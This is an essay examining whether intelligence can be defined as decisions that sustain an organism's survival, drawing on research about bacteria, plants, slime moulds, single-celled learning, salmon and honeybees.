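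A thermostat normally regulates a room and not itself, but in some settings it can meet the survival definition. If one hangs in a mountain hut and its electronics fail below minus 20 degrees, it keeps itself working by switching on the heating. Scrambling its sensor would make it break sooner, so it would also pass Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test for useful information. And if intelligence is an ability, an identical thermostat in Florida has it too, though it will never need it. Requiring a system to build its own control mechanisms, as a cell does, would exclude both thermostats, but the survival definition doesn't include that requirement.

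A virus particle does almost nothing outside a cell, but some viruses seem to make a choice once inside one. Phage lambda, which infects *E. coli*, either copies itself at once and bursts the cell, or inserts its genes into the cell's DNA and waits. It is more likely to wait if the cell is starving or if several viruses have infected it together. This looks like a decision, but it helps the virus's genes last, not the original particle, whose empty shell remains outside the cell.

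Bacteria easily count as adaptive. Whether they pursue goals flexibly depends on how much flexibility one requires. *E. coli* can find food in many different surroundings, but it uses the same few routines each time, and it is hard to see how anyone could give it a new goal.

A firm can take up almost any goal, and it uses its income to pay staff and replace worn-out equipment. If its cash runs low, it can borrow or cut costs before the money is gone, which looks like adaptivity. The dispute is over whether the firm or its managers do these things. The managers could all leave and be perfectly well, so the decisions don't sustain their own existence. The survival definition can count the firm as intelligent if one treats it as an individual, but it doesn't specify when to do so.

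The definition excludes stones, flames and most thermostats, so the objection that it is too broad fails for them. The objection is stronger for bacteria and plants, which the definition clearly includes.

### Mayr and the bacteria

In 1995 the astrophysicist Carl Sagan and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr debated the search for extraterrestrial intelligence in a newsletter, *Bioastronomy News*. Sagan thought that evolution favours intelligence, so there should be other civilisations to find. According to the biologist Slijepcevic in *The Astrobiological Cat*, Mayr replied that human-level intelligence must be extremely rare, because in evolution it is better to be stupid. Bacteria survive all sorts of planetary catastrophes, while big brains lead to powerful technologies that bring the risk of nuclear war, plague and environmental ruin.

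Mayr took for granted that bacteria are stupid. Someone who measures intelligence by survival can't assume this, because if bacteria survive better than people, they would seem to be more intelligent.

Slijepcevic comes close to accepting this. He calls Mayr's claim false because bacteria aren't stupid at all. They detect light, exchange genes across the planet and regulate the cycles of carbon and nitrogen, and have done so for most of the Earth's history. But he is describing all bacteria together as one "superorganism". The survival definition concerns individuals, and a single *E. coli* in good conditions divides after about 20 minutes.

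Bacteria as a group would be hard to wipe out even if each one were no better at surviving than a person. Slijepcevic puts their number at about 10³⁰. Suppose a catastrophe gave every bacterium and every human the same one-in-a-trillion chance of survival. About 10¹⁸ bacteria would survive, but there would be less than a 1% chance that any of the eight billion humans did. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets a vast range of species against one.

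A better comparison is how much each individual's decisions contribute to its survival. A person who chose at random what to drink and where to walk would probably die within days. A bacterium in a rich broth could lose its ability to sense its surroundings and do almost as well as before. By this standard, people would probably rank far above bacteria in most places where people live.

Mayr's worry about technology still matters, but it concerns the survival of the species rather than of individuals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that technology cuts a person's yearly risk of dying from 3% to 1% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of a disaster that kills everyone. The total risk is now about 1.5%, so the average person lives roughly 67 years instead of 33. Yet the same decisions leave humanity with less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years. A defender of the survival definition can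 therefore accept everything Mayr said and still rank people highly, provided that the definition counts only the survival of individuals.

Some defenders of a biological definition look beyond individuals. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas, the best-known advocate of plant intelligence, writes in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026) that plants dominate the Earth and calls this "a good measure of evolutionary success and intelligent capability". His earlier article *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* uses the number of seeds as a proxy for fitness and treats fitter plants as more intelligent. This raises Mayr's problem. Wheat covers a large part of the world's farmland, mostly because people sow it. Many plants also die soon after setting seed, so a plant that produces many seeds may have a short life.

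### Peas with their roots in two pots

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, tested whether a plant would gamble when short of food. They split each plant's roots between two pots, using a method described in an earlier pea study, *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*. Researchers cut the tip off a seedling's main root so that it grows two equal roots, then plant each root in its own pot. Because both roots belong to one plant, differences between plants can't explain why one pot ends up with more root than the other.

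In a preliminary experiment, Dener and colleagues gave one pot more nutrients, and the plants grew more roots there. They then gave both pots the same average amount, but kept the amount constant in one and varied it in the other. Taylor reports in *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported* that the experiment ran for three months, after which the researchers weighed the roots in each pot.

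The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016) gives these figures, along with the human example of choosing between $800 and a coin toss for $1,000. The $800 is better on average, but someone stranded far from home who needs $900 for the fare should toss the coin. The made-up forager that takes the risky food before a cold night is in the same position.

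The result matches what *risk sensitivity theory* predicts for animals, although animals' behaviour often fits the theory poorly. The result doesn't show that the peas detect risk. Dener and colleagues point out that roots may respond non-linearly to nitrogen, which could produce some of the effect.

Suppose a root grows by 0, 1 or 4 units a week when the nutrient level is 0, 1 or 2. It grows by 1 unit a week in a pot kept at level 1, and by an average of 2 in a pot that alternates between 0 and 2. Now suppose growth levels off in rich soil, so that levels of 8, 10 and 12 produce 17, 20 and 21 units. The root grows by 20 units a week in a pot kept at level 10, but by an average of only 19 in a pot that alternates between 8 and 12. The plant's preference has switched from the alternating pot to the constant one, although each root responded only to the nutrients around it at the time and nothing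 in the plant compared the pots.

In Oxford University's account, Alex Kacelnik, one of the researchers, declined to conclude that plants are intelligent in the sense people use for animals, but said one could model their decisions as if the plants were. He told The Wire that nutrients affect each root and the whole plant differently, and that the two effects must combine to give the right response, though nobody yet knew how. Another of the researchers, Hagai Shemesh, guessed that plants have "an arsenal of simple rules".

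The survival definition can count reflexes as intelligent, so the switch could follow a simple rule and still qualify. A bigger gap in the evidence is that root weight doesn't measure survival. Showing that the switch keeps peas alive would require comparing plants that switch with plants that don't, in soils poor enough to kill some of them.

### The dispute over plant intelligence

Trewavas defines intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime, and he calls behaviour adaptive if it improves the chance of survival. His definition is very close to the survival definition. One of his examples is *Polygonum cespitosum*, a small flowering plant. Seedlings in dry soil grow far more root and much less shoot than usual. Seedlings in shade grow larger, thinner leaves, which catch more light. Trewavas considers both changes intelligent for the same reason he considers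 a zebra's flight from a lion intelligent.

Paco Calvo and Miguel Segundo-Ortin, philosophers at the University of Murcia, make a more cautious case in *Decision Making in Plants* (Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023). They take no position on whether plants are intelligent, and argue only that if bacteria make decisions, plants do too. Like Bechtel and Bich, they say a decision must rest on an evaluation of the alternatives. Dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards a tomato plant rather than a wheat seedling if it can reach both, but grows towards the wheat if there is nothing else.

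Their best evidence may be the roots of *Abutilon theophrasti*, a common weed. When the plant grows alone, its roots spread out evenly, even if the nutrients are patchy. When it has a neighbour, its roots avoid the neighbour's, but less so if the nutrients are patchy. No rule based only on nutrients or only on neighbours would predict all of this, so the plant must somehow combine the two kinds of information.

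Opponents mostly accept such findings but reject the vocabulary. Robinson, Draguhn and Taiz (2020), in *Plant “intelligence” changes nothing*, write that plants are intelligent only in the loose sense that smartphones and "intelligent machines" are. Ecologists use a plant's "strategy" to mean behaviour shaped by natural selection, not something the plant has worked out. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Plant sentience*, accuse proponents of redefining accepted cognitive terms and of assuming that plants must be either hardwired or sentient, when there are other possibilities.

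Much of this criticism is about consciousness, which the survival definition doesn't require. According to a summary in *Plant emotion revisited*, Mallatt and colleagues have also argued that all organisms show goal-directed behaviour, so such behaviour can't prove that plants are conscious. Trewavas agrees that all organisms behave this way, but concludes from this that they are all intelligent.

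The latest dispute began in 2024, when the historian Sharon Kingsland and the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz accused advocates of plant intelligence of misusing historical sources. One of their examples is a sentence that Trewavas had attributed to Charles Darwin, which bases intelligence on "how efficient a species becomes at doing the things they need to survive". The quotation isn't genuine. If it were, it would make Darwin an early supporter of something like the survival definition. Calvo, Raja and Segundo-Ortin (2024), in *Don’t jump the gun quite yet*, conceded the point and promised not to use the quotation again. Trewavas (2024), in *Plant intelligence dux*, replied that the sentence summarises Darwin's view and that whether he wrote those exact words is "irrelevant to me". Who wrote the sentence doesn't affect the merits of the definition, though it matters a good deal to a claim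 about Darwin.

Calvo and colleagues also argue that physiology alone can't settle the question. They want botanists to follow scientists who study animal intelligence, who look at behaviour and not just at how the heart and muscles work. This is a reasonable research proposal, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that plants have any behaviour that physiology leaves unexplained.

Nick (2025) complained in *Understanding otherness*, an editorial on the exchange, that neither side had presented new experiments designed to test whether plants are intelligent. He asked everyone to define their terms and then test for abilities that intelligence requires, such as anticipating a challenge or adjusting to conflicting signals.

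Writers on plants still use "intelligence" and "cognition" inconsistently. Florka (2025), in *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, concludes that plants have a kind of intelligence but no cognition. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, suggests that intelligence is one manifestation of cognition, but later describes cognition as the stronger claim to make about a plant. These last two claims can't both be right, because if everything intelligent is cognitive, then calling a plant intelligent already implies that it has cognition. People who agree on all the facts about plants could easily disagree about which term applies to them.

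### What the replies cost

Trewavas accepts the definition's breadth. "Life itself is intelligent", he writes, and he thinks biologists should stop modelling the word on one species. This is consistent, and it avoids having to draw a line between a plant and an amoeba. But nobody would learn anything about a newly discovered organism by hearing that it is intelligent, because they could already infer that from its being alive. Coelho Mollo's objection that "cognition" already serves this purpose applies fully here. Accepting the breadth also doesn't help with the ranking, and Trewavas's own attempts to rank by dominance and by seeds are the weakest part of his case.

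Speaking of degrees of intelligence is more informative. A biologist could say that a plant which adjusts to drought, shade and neighbours has more intelligence than one that adjusts only to drought. Sims, who defends a broad view of cognition, points out that even if every organism does some cognitive things, it doesn't follow that everything it does is cognitive. Similarly, a pea plant might show a little intelligence in where it grows its roots and none in how its cells burn sugar.

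If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition needs a scale for measuring it. Two pea plants in the same soil are easy to compare, but comparing a pea plant with a crow requires deciding how to weigh surviving a drought against escaping a hawk. Without such a scale, saying that bacteria have a little intelligence and humans have a lot adds nothing to what people believed before the definition.

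The most direct way to narrow the definition is to add a condition. Requiring adaptivity, the obvious candidate, would exclude little that the requirement for decisions doesn't already exclude. Bacteria and plants would still qualify, and so would the thermostat in the mountain hut, on a generous reading.

Rosciglione proposes stricter conditions, though for cognition rather than intelligence. An organism has to do more than keep itself alive. It has to integrate several signals, select flexibly among responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in a way that can't be described as a simple stimulus and response. Most plant behavior doesn't meet these conditions, and selective root growth is only a possible candidate.

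If a defender of the survival definition adopted these conditions, the definition would no longer include nearly everything alive. But the reflexes Bruiger discusses would no longer count as intelligent, as they don't under Wang's definition. The conditions also don't mention survival, so a crow that solves a puzzle out of curiosity could meet all of them. The defender would then have to explain why the crow's behaviour isn't intelligent or give up survival as the measure.

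The pea experiment would be easier to interpret if someone kept one pot constant and changed only whether the other pot varied. If the root in the constant pot grew the same amount either way, the apparent gamble would be two roots each responding to its own soil. If it grew less when the other pot became the better choice, the plant would be adjusting as a whole, though a simple rule might still explain how.

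## Whether intelligence requires learning

If a simple rule explains where a pea plant grows its roots, that rule probably evolved long before the plant sprouted. Many people therefore feel that a good reflex should be credited to natural selection, and that an individual is intelligent only if it can learn something for itself. They would also deny that the hypothetical forager is intelligent if its rule is innate, since it would choose its food just as well on the day it hatched.

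People who hold this view usually require *learning*, a lasting change in behaviour caused by an individual's own past experience. George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, made learning the criterion of mind in *Animal Intelligence* (1882). He asked whether an animal makes new adjustments, or changes old ones, because of what has happened to it. He meant this as a test for minds rather than a definition, and he allowed that some minds might be too simple to pass.

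Trewavas defines intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively within an individual's lifetime, a definition he took from David Stenhouse's *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1974). This definition does not require learning. A *Polygonum* seedling meets it by growing thinner leaves in shade, even if it has never experienced shade before. In *Learning Our Way to Intelligence* (2015), the philosopher Ellen Fridland argues instead that even behaviour that suits its circumstances perfectly is not intelligent unless the individual can adapt it by learning.

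One difficulty for the argument from credit is that natural selection also produced the ability to learn. If selection gets the credit for producing a reflex, it seems to deserve credit for whatever a learner does too. Defenders of Fridland's view can answer that selection produced the ability to learn but not what each animal learns. A rat that finds out which of two levers delivers food knows something none of its ancestors could have known. This seems right, but it makes credit a matter of degree, because an animal's inherited senses and appetites still limit what it can learn.

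### The digger wasp

The standard example of a mindless routine is the nesting behaviour of a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times, and she never took it straight in. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett later made the story famous as a warning that clever-looking behaviour can be mechanical.

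In *The Sphex story* (2013), Fred Keijzer went back to the original observations and found that the results had always been mixed. Fabre found other wasps that stopped inspecting the burrow after he had moved the cricket two or three times, and pulled it straight inside. These wasps don't normally repeat the inspection endlessly, but people who retold the story mostly left that out.

Even the stubborn wasp is a poor example for this debate. The cricket is food for her young, so a perfect version of the routine wouldn't sustain her own existence or count as intelligence under the survival definition. Rigidity in one task also doesn't show that an animal can't learn another. When Niko Tinbergen moved a ring of pine cones away from the nest of a different digger wasp, the returning wasp searched inside the ring, so she must have learned what her nest's surroundings looked like.

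### Habituation and association

Whether a learning requirement would exclude bacteria, plants and slime moulds depends on which of them can learn, and on what counts as learning. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, start by defining learning broadly as any persistent, adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. They point out that this definition also includes changes nobody wants to count as learning, such as growing up or getting hungry. The methylation that lets *E. coli* compare its surroundings with those a few seconds ago is also hard to classify, because it depends on experience but lasts only briefly.

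Researchers therefore look for specific kinds of learning. *Habituation* is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains. An experimenter has to rule out tiredness and dulled senses as the cause, usually by showing that the organism still responds to a different stimulus.

*Association* links two things. In the version Ivan Pavlov made famous, a dog hears a sound before it gets food, and eventually the sound alone makes it salivate. *Debunking a myth* describes a more advanced version, in which an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat presses a lever by accident, gets food and then presses it deliberately.

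Association is much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a cell gets a weak tap followed by a strong one, and later responds more to weak taps. It may have learned that weak taps predict strong ones, or the strong taps may have made it more sensitive to any tap. To tell which happened, the experimenter has to give other cells the same taps at unrelated times. If those cells become equally responsive, the pairing did not cause the change.

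### Slime moulds and *Stentor*

The evidence for habituation in single cells is good. *Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that can spread over several centimetres as one giant cell with many nuclei. In a 2016 experiment, Boisseau and colleagues put each slime mould on a patch of food and connected the patch to fresh food with a bridge of agar jelly. Each slime mould crossed one bridge a day, according to *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. Some slime moulds had bridges containing quinine, a bitter substance that slime moulds avoid, and others had plain bridges.

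At first the slime moulds were reluctant to cross the quinine, but over five days they gradually stopped avoiding it. Those that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so they weren't just tired or unable to taste anything. *Thoughts from the forest floor* adds that the habituation survived when a trained slime mould fused with a genetically identical one. In a later experiment, *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* followed the same procedure and also found habituation, after four days.

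It's less clear what the slime mould stores. It absorbs and retains quinine during training, and this seems to be closely involved in the habituation. But the "memory" is probably not just stored quinine, because the later study also found that the slime mould's network of internal tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh during training, and that disturbing the network affected its behaviour.

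*Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long, anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. When something jolts it, it contracts into a ball. This may save it from a predator, but it can't feed while contracted, so it benefits from ignoring harmless jolts. After repeated taps, fewer and fewer cells contract. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues found that individual cells tend to stop responding abruptly rather than gradually, and that habituated cells still respond to a stronger tap, which is evidence against exhaustion as the cause.

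The learning mechanism in *Stentor* partly resembles the one in animals. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* uses molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) found that two drugs that stop cells from making proteins made *Stentor* habituate faster, whereas such drugs usually interfere with lasting memories in animals.

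The same work found that the memory survives cell division. This makes it hard to credit the learning to an individual cell, because both new cells ignore taps even though the learning took place before either existed as a separate cell. One could say that the parent lives on in both of them. If it does not, the parent learned the habit and the new cells inherited it.

### Peas in a maze

The best-known claim of associative learning outside the animal kingdom comes from *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016). The researchers grew pea seedlings in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew into one arm of the tube for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour. For some plants the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for the others it was always in the opposite arm.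 The light kept switching sides, so the fan was the only cue to where it would appear.

On the fourth day, when the seedlings reached the fork, some got the fan without light. The researchers placed it so that a plant relying on the fan would grow away from the arm that had last been lit. All 19 untouched control plants grew towards the last light. Of the plants that got the fan, 62% in one group and 69% in the other grew into the arm where the fan's position indicated light would appear.

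Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who didn't know how each plant had been trained recorded which way it grew. In this table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect.

| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | 13 tested, 10 controls, *p* = 0.0027 | 61 tested, 60 controls, *p* = 0.335 |
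| Fan and light in opposite arms | 13 tested, 9 controls, *p* = 0.0017 | 42 tested, 40 controls, *p* = 0.387 |
| Controls that grew towards the last light | All | A slight majority |

The last row matters most because the test depends on untrained growth being predictable, and in Markel's experiment it was nearly random. That makes learning much harder to detect, so the failure to find it is fairly weak evidence that peas can't learn. The experiment also lost about 40% of its plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

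The low *p* values in the original experiment show that the fan changed how the peas grew, but not that the peas used it to predict where light would appear. Markel points out that wind might interfere with growth towards light, leaving the plants to grow either way at random. Across the two groups, 17 of the 26 plants grew the way the fan predicted. If their directions had been random, 17 or more would have done so about 8% of the time, which isn't rare enough to rule out chance. In a second experiment, most of the peas trained during their daytime again grew towards the fan, which somewhat strengthens the case for learning. Markel tested for interference and found no significant effect, but the peas in that test hardly grew towards the last light in the first place, so there was little growth for the wind to interfere with.

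The two sides haven't agreed on why the replication failed. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, called Markel's protocol unsuitable for testing association. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, compared the two set-ups and argued that the differences couldn't explain the failure. One difference was the variety of pea, because Markel couldn't get the original one. A similar, seemingly minor difference once misled researchers about *Stentor*. Jennings had reported that one species, *Stentor roeseli*, tries a series of different ways to avoid an irritant. Experts largely dismissed this after a failed replication, until researchers noticed that the replication had used the wrong species. When they tested the right one, they saw the behaviour Jennings had reported.

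So far, nobody outside the original group has reproduced the finding of conditioning in peas. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier experiments on plant learning, most of them from the 1960s, which found some positive results but no replications.

### Gelber's wire and the sceptics

In the early 1950s Beatrice Gelber tried to train *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of the cells for 15 seconds, and on every third dip she coated it with bacteria. Afterwards more of the cells clung to the wire even when it was clean. Cells exposed only to a clean wire didn't do this. In later experiments the cells stayed away from the wire in the dark. The effect lasted for three hours if the training sessions were well spaced, but not if they were close together.

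Gelber's critics thought she had left food in the water. The psychologist Donald Jensen found large numbers of bacteria near where the wire had been, so the cells may have been gathering to feed on them. Gelber answered that she stirred the dish between trials, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then reproduced her effect, but found that it disappeared if they stirred the dish vigorously after the last training trial.

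Gershman and colleagues interpret this finding differently. Animals lose a conditioned response if food becomes as common without the signal as with it, and stirring spreads the food away from the wire. On this reading, stirring taught the cells that the wire no longer meant food, rather than removing a confounding factor. That is possible, but a single stir is very little training, and the leftover-food explanation predicts the same result. A better test would be to move trained cells into fresh fluid and offer them a clean wire. Gershman and colleagues concede that her experiments had limitations but conclude that they "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning, which seems too strong.

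Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *Where Association Ends*. They reviewed experiments on invertebrates, plants and single cells. Researchers had found associative learning in a growing number of invertebrate groups, but a century of attempts had produced no adequate evidence of it in plants or single-celled organisms. The review judged this evidence by the standards of animal psychology, where researchers have spent decades working out the experimental controls.

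Some of the *Paramecium* experiments did include such controls. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, paired a vibration with an electric shock, and their cells increasingly jerked backwards at the vibration alone. Cells that received both at unrelated times showed no sustained increase. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experiment didn't rule out a general rise in jumpiness, though the unpaired cells were there to detect exactly that. A bigger problem is that experiments of this kind using shock or heat have given inconsistent results.

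The single-celled organisms Loy and colleagues discuss are paramecia and *Physarum*. Even Chris Reid, a sympathetic researcher who studies slime moulds, agrees with them about *Physarum*. He told The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* that slime moulds haven't yet shown convincing association. He was more impressed by work on other amoebae. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues reported conditioning in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), and in 2021 an international team reported it in three species. Amoebae in an electric field normally crawl towards the cathode. The team put attractive food molecules at the other electrode, and the trained cells kept crawling there after the food was gone.

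The newest result is on *Stentor*, from a team that includes Gershman. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports that the team gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong tap, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over about the first ten pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap. With further pairs, the response faded again. One might expect this rise and fall if the cells first learned the association and then habituated to the taps. It could also come from jumpiness followed by habituation, so the comparison with unpaired taps matters a great deal.

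Failures to condition an organism don't show much by themselves. Planarian flatworms have brains, and psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that they can be conditioned. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes attempts using old and new methods. In one test, 18 worms received weak ultraviolet light followed by a shock, and their responses to the light didn't increase over five rounds of training. If an animal with a brain can fail like this, a pea plant's failure is little evidence that learning requires a brain. The worms' failure also suggests that some of the old positive results were wrong, and Loy and colleagues take the same view of the results for cells.

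Habituation is well established in organisms without a nervous system. Associative learning in single cells has become more plausible since 2021, but the evidence still comes from a few laboratories, and associative learning in plants is unproven.

### Learning that keeps nothing alive

Some experiments have found features of learning in things that don't benefit from it. Memories usually last longer when people or animals spread out their practice. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Kukushkin and colleagues looked for the same effect in human cells in a dish, including kidney cells. They altered the cells to make a glowing protein when CREB, a molecule that helps neurons form lasting memories, became active. Four short pulses of a drug, spaced apart, produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than one long pulse. *Consciousness emerges from temporal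 integration across biological scales* takes this to show that memory doesn't depend on neurons.

The experiment shows that a cell's chemistry can register the timing of past events. But the kidney cells' "behaviour" was to produce a glowing protein, which the researchers had engineered them to do, and there is no reason to think that this helped them survive.

Simulated gene networks are further still from a living organism. Genes switch each other on and off through the proteins they produce, and a computer model can track how active each one is. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* explains how Pavlov's terms can apply. Heat or a poison immediately changes the activity of many genes, as food makes a dog salivate, while a milder stimulus has little or no effect, like the sound before training. Researchers can then test whether the mild stimulus has more effect after the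 two have occurred together. Pigozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, trained models of such networks in this way. They found that training increased a measure of how far a network acts as a whole, not just as a set of separate parts.

This is evidence of what networks of this type could do, not of what any cell has learned. It also shows that some kinds of learning require very little. *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal genetic circuits for habituation. If a few genes are enough, a definition of intelligence that requires learning, and counts habituation as learning, will include almost as much as the survival definition does.

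### What a learning requirement would do to the definition

Even if all the positive results hold up and most living things can learn, the survival definition doesn't require learning for intelligence. It would count a cell's fixed reflexes as part of its intelligence whether or not the cell could also habituate, and it would exclude any learning that didn't help the cell survive.

Learning does count toward intelligence under this definition when it helps the learner survive. Suppose the made-up forager predicts the night's weather from the smell of the wind, and the smell that means a warm night in half the places it might live means a cold night in the other half. A forager with the old fixed rule does well in one kind of place and terribly in the other. A learner plays safe until it knows what the smell means, then chooses its food by need. The table gives each forager's chance of surviving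 ten nights.

| Forager | Smell has its old meaning | Smell has the opposite meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 5.6% | 0.0001% | 2.8% |
| Learns in one night | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Learns in three nights | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The quick learner does best on average, but the slow one does worse than the forager that can't learn. This fits the view Bruiger and Wang share about when learning is worth having. One can measure how much learning contributes by wiping the quick learner's memory every evening. The learner would then keep playing safe, and its chance of surviving ten nights would drop from 3.8% to 0.1%. This is like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, which scrambles what an animal senses, but applied to memory.

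Someone who thinks intelligence requires learning will object to the first column, where the smell keeps its old meaning and the survival definition ranks the fixed rule above both learners. Romanes's test would favour the learners, because the forager with the fixed rule has never changed its behaviour as a result of experience.

As a compromise, requiring only that an intelligent organism be able to learn something would change very little. *Stentor* and slime moulds would still qualify. A forager with a fixed rule about food would also qualify if it could get used to a harmless noise, so its food rule would count as intelligent because of an unrelated ability.

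A stricter definition would count only decisions that the individual has learned to make. This would answer the complaint about credit, but it would exclude all the reflexes that Bruiger wanted to include, along with most of what bacteria do to stay alive. The decisions would still have to serve survival, so learning where to find water would count but learning a tune wouldn't. That requirement is hard to defend if the credit is for learning. A rat that learns a maze for food when it is starving may learn another just as well when it is full and exploring. Under the stricter definition, the rat would be intelligent in the first maze but not in the second, though it had done the same thing in both.

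## Whether survival is the right aim

Running a second maze neither helps nor harms the rat's survival. Other animals use their abilities in ways that shorten their lives, and some die as a direct result. Under the survival definition, an animal is no more intelligent for making such decisions, however well it makes them, and may be less so.

### Salmon, bees and infected cells

Gems, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Reproductive Suicide*, describe how Pacific salmon die after returning to their home river to spawn. Hormones from the growing testes and ovaries make the fish produce more corticosteroids, which free up energy for breeding but weaken their immune defences. Their liver, kidneys, heart and gut deteriorate, and they die a week or two after spawning. Blocking sexual maturation prevents all this and can greatly lengthen their lives. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in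 *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, the fish don't die directly of exhaustion, and how often they mate makes no difference.

A mature salmon that got lost on the way would therefore probably die at about the same time, so finding the river doesn't count as intelligent under the survival definition, even though it is an impressive feat of navigation. Maturing kills the fish. If "decision" is as broad as Bechtel and Bich make it, the hormonal switch to maturity may also count as a decision, and it would be a terrible one for the salmon's survival.

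Breeding once and dying can still be the best way to leave offspring. Suppose one fish puts everything into a single spawning, dies, and leaves four surviving young, while another holds something back and leaves three each time it spawns. If the second fish has a 50% chance of living to each further spawning, it leaves six young on average. If the chance is only 10%, it leaves about 3.3, fewer than the fish that spawns once. This fits a review by Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, which found that species in which females breed once and die tend to have dangerous breeding migrations or harsh seasons, so a parent that held back would have had poor prospects. About 5,000 of the million named animal species breed only once.

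A honeybee's sting is more clearly a decision. When a bee stings a mammal, the barbs on her sting catch in its elastic skin and tear the sting out of her body, and she dies. Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, explain that a bee facing a threat either attacks or retreats, depending largely on an alarm pheromone, a scent that other bees release. She becomes more likely to sting as the scent gets stronger, but less likely at very high concentrations. This may stop the colony from wasting workers on an intruder that has already been stung enough. A bee can also help by running into the hive to spread the alarm, which takes her to safety. In one simulated attack, fewer than 3% of the guard bees stung.

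Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test gives a bee's information about an attack negative value for her own survival, because a bee that couldn't smell the alarm would sting less readily and would probably live longer. The test gives the same result for the mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. This is awkward because the bacterium has a defect and the bee is doing what healthy bees do.

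Some bacteria infected by a virus kill themselves before the virus has finished copying itself. The infected cell would probably have died within the hour, so it gives up very little, and its neighbours escape a burst of new viruses. Sick workers of the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus* similarly leave the nest to die, which protects the others from infection. Sun, Haynes and Zhou (2018), in *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects*, list a shorter life for the ant among the costs of this behaviour.

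### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in the 1960s how natural selection can favour such acts. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if it harms that animal, because the relatives are likely to carry copies of it. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* states the rule, selection makes a trait more common if and only if

$$rb - c > 0$$

In the simplest use of the rule, *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the same gene than a random member of the population. It is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a parent or child and about 0 for a stranger.

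Suppose a badger attacks a hive and has a 50% chance of destroying the colony. If 200 workers sting it and die, the chance falls to 10%. A colony that survives will produce ten more young that go on to breed, all of them the queen's. The stings therefore save four of these young on average, or 0.02 for each dead worker, after allowing for the work she would have done. The queen is her mother, so *r* is 1/2 and *rb* is 0.01. Workers hardly ever breed, so her own expected loss might be 0.001 offspring. Subtracting this from *rb* leaves 0.009, so selection favours stinging. If she could have expected one offspring of her own, the result would be −0.99 and selection would favour fleeing.

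In Hamilton's rule, a helper's death matters only through the offspring she would have had and any help she would have given to relatives, not through the years of life she loses. A worker bee can therefore lose her whole remaining life at almost no cost in Hamilton's sense. *Appetite for self-destruction*, a paper on stingless bees that bite intruders and die, similarly argues that selection favours suicidal defence if it does more for the worker's inclusive fitness than a safer defence would. Inclusive fitness counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own.

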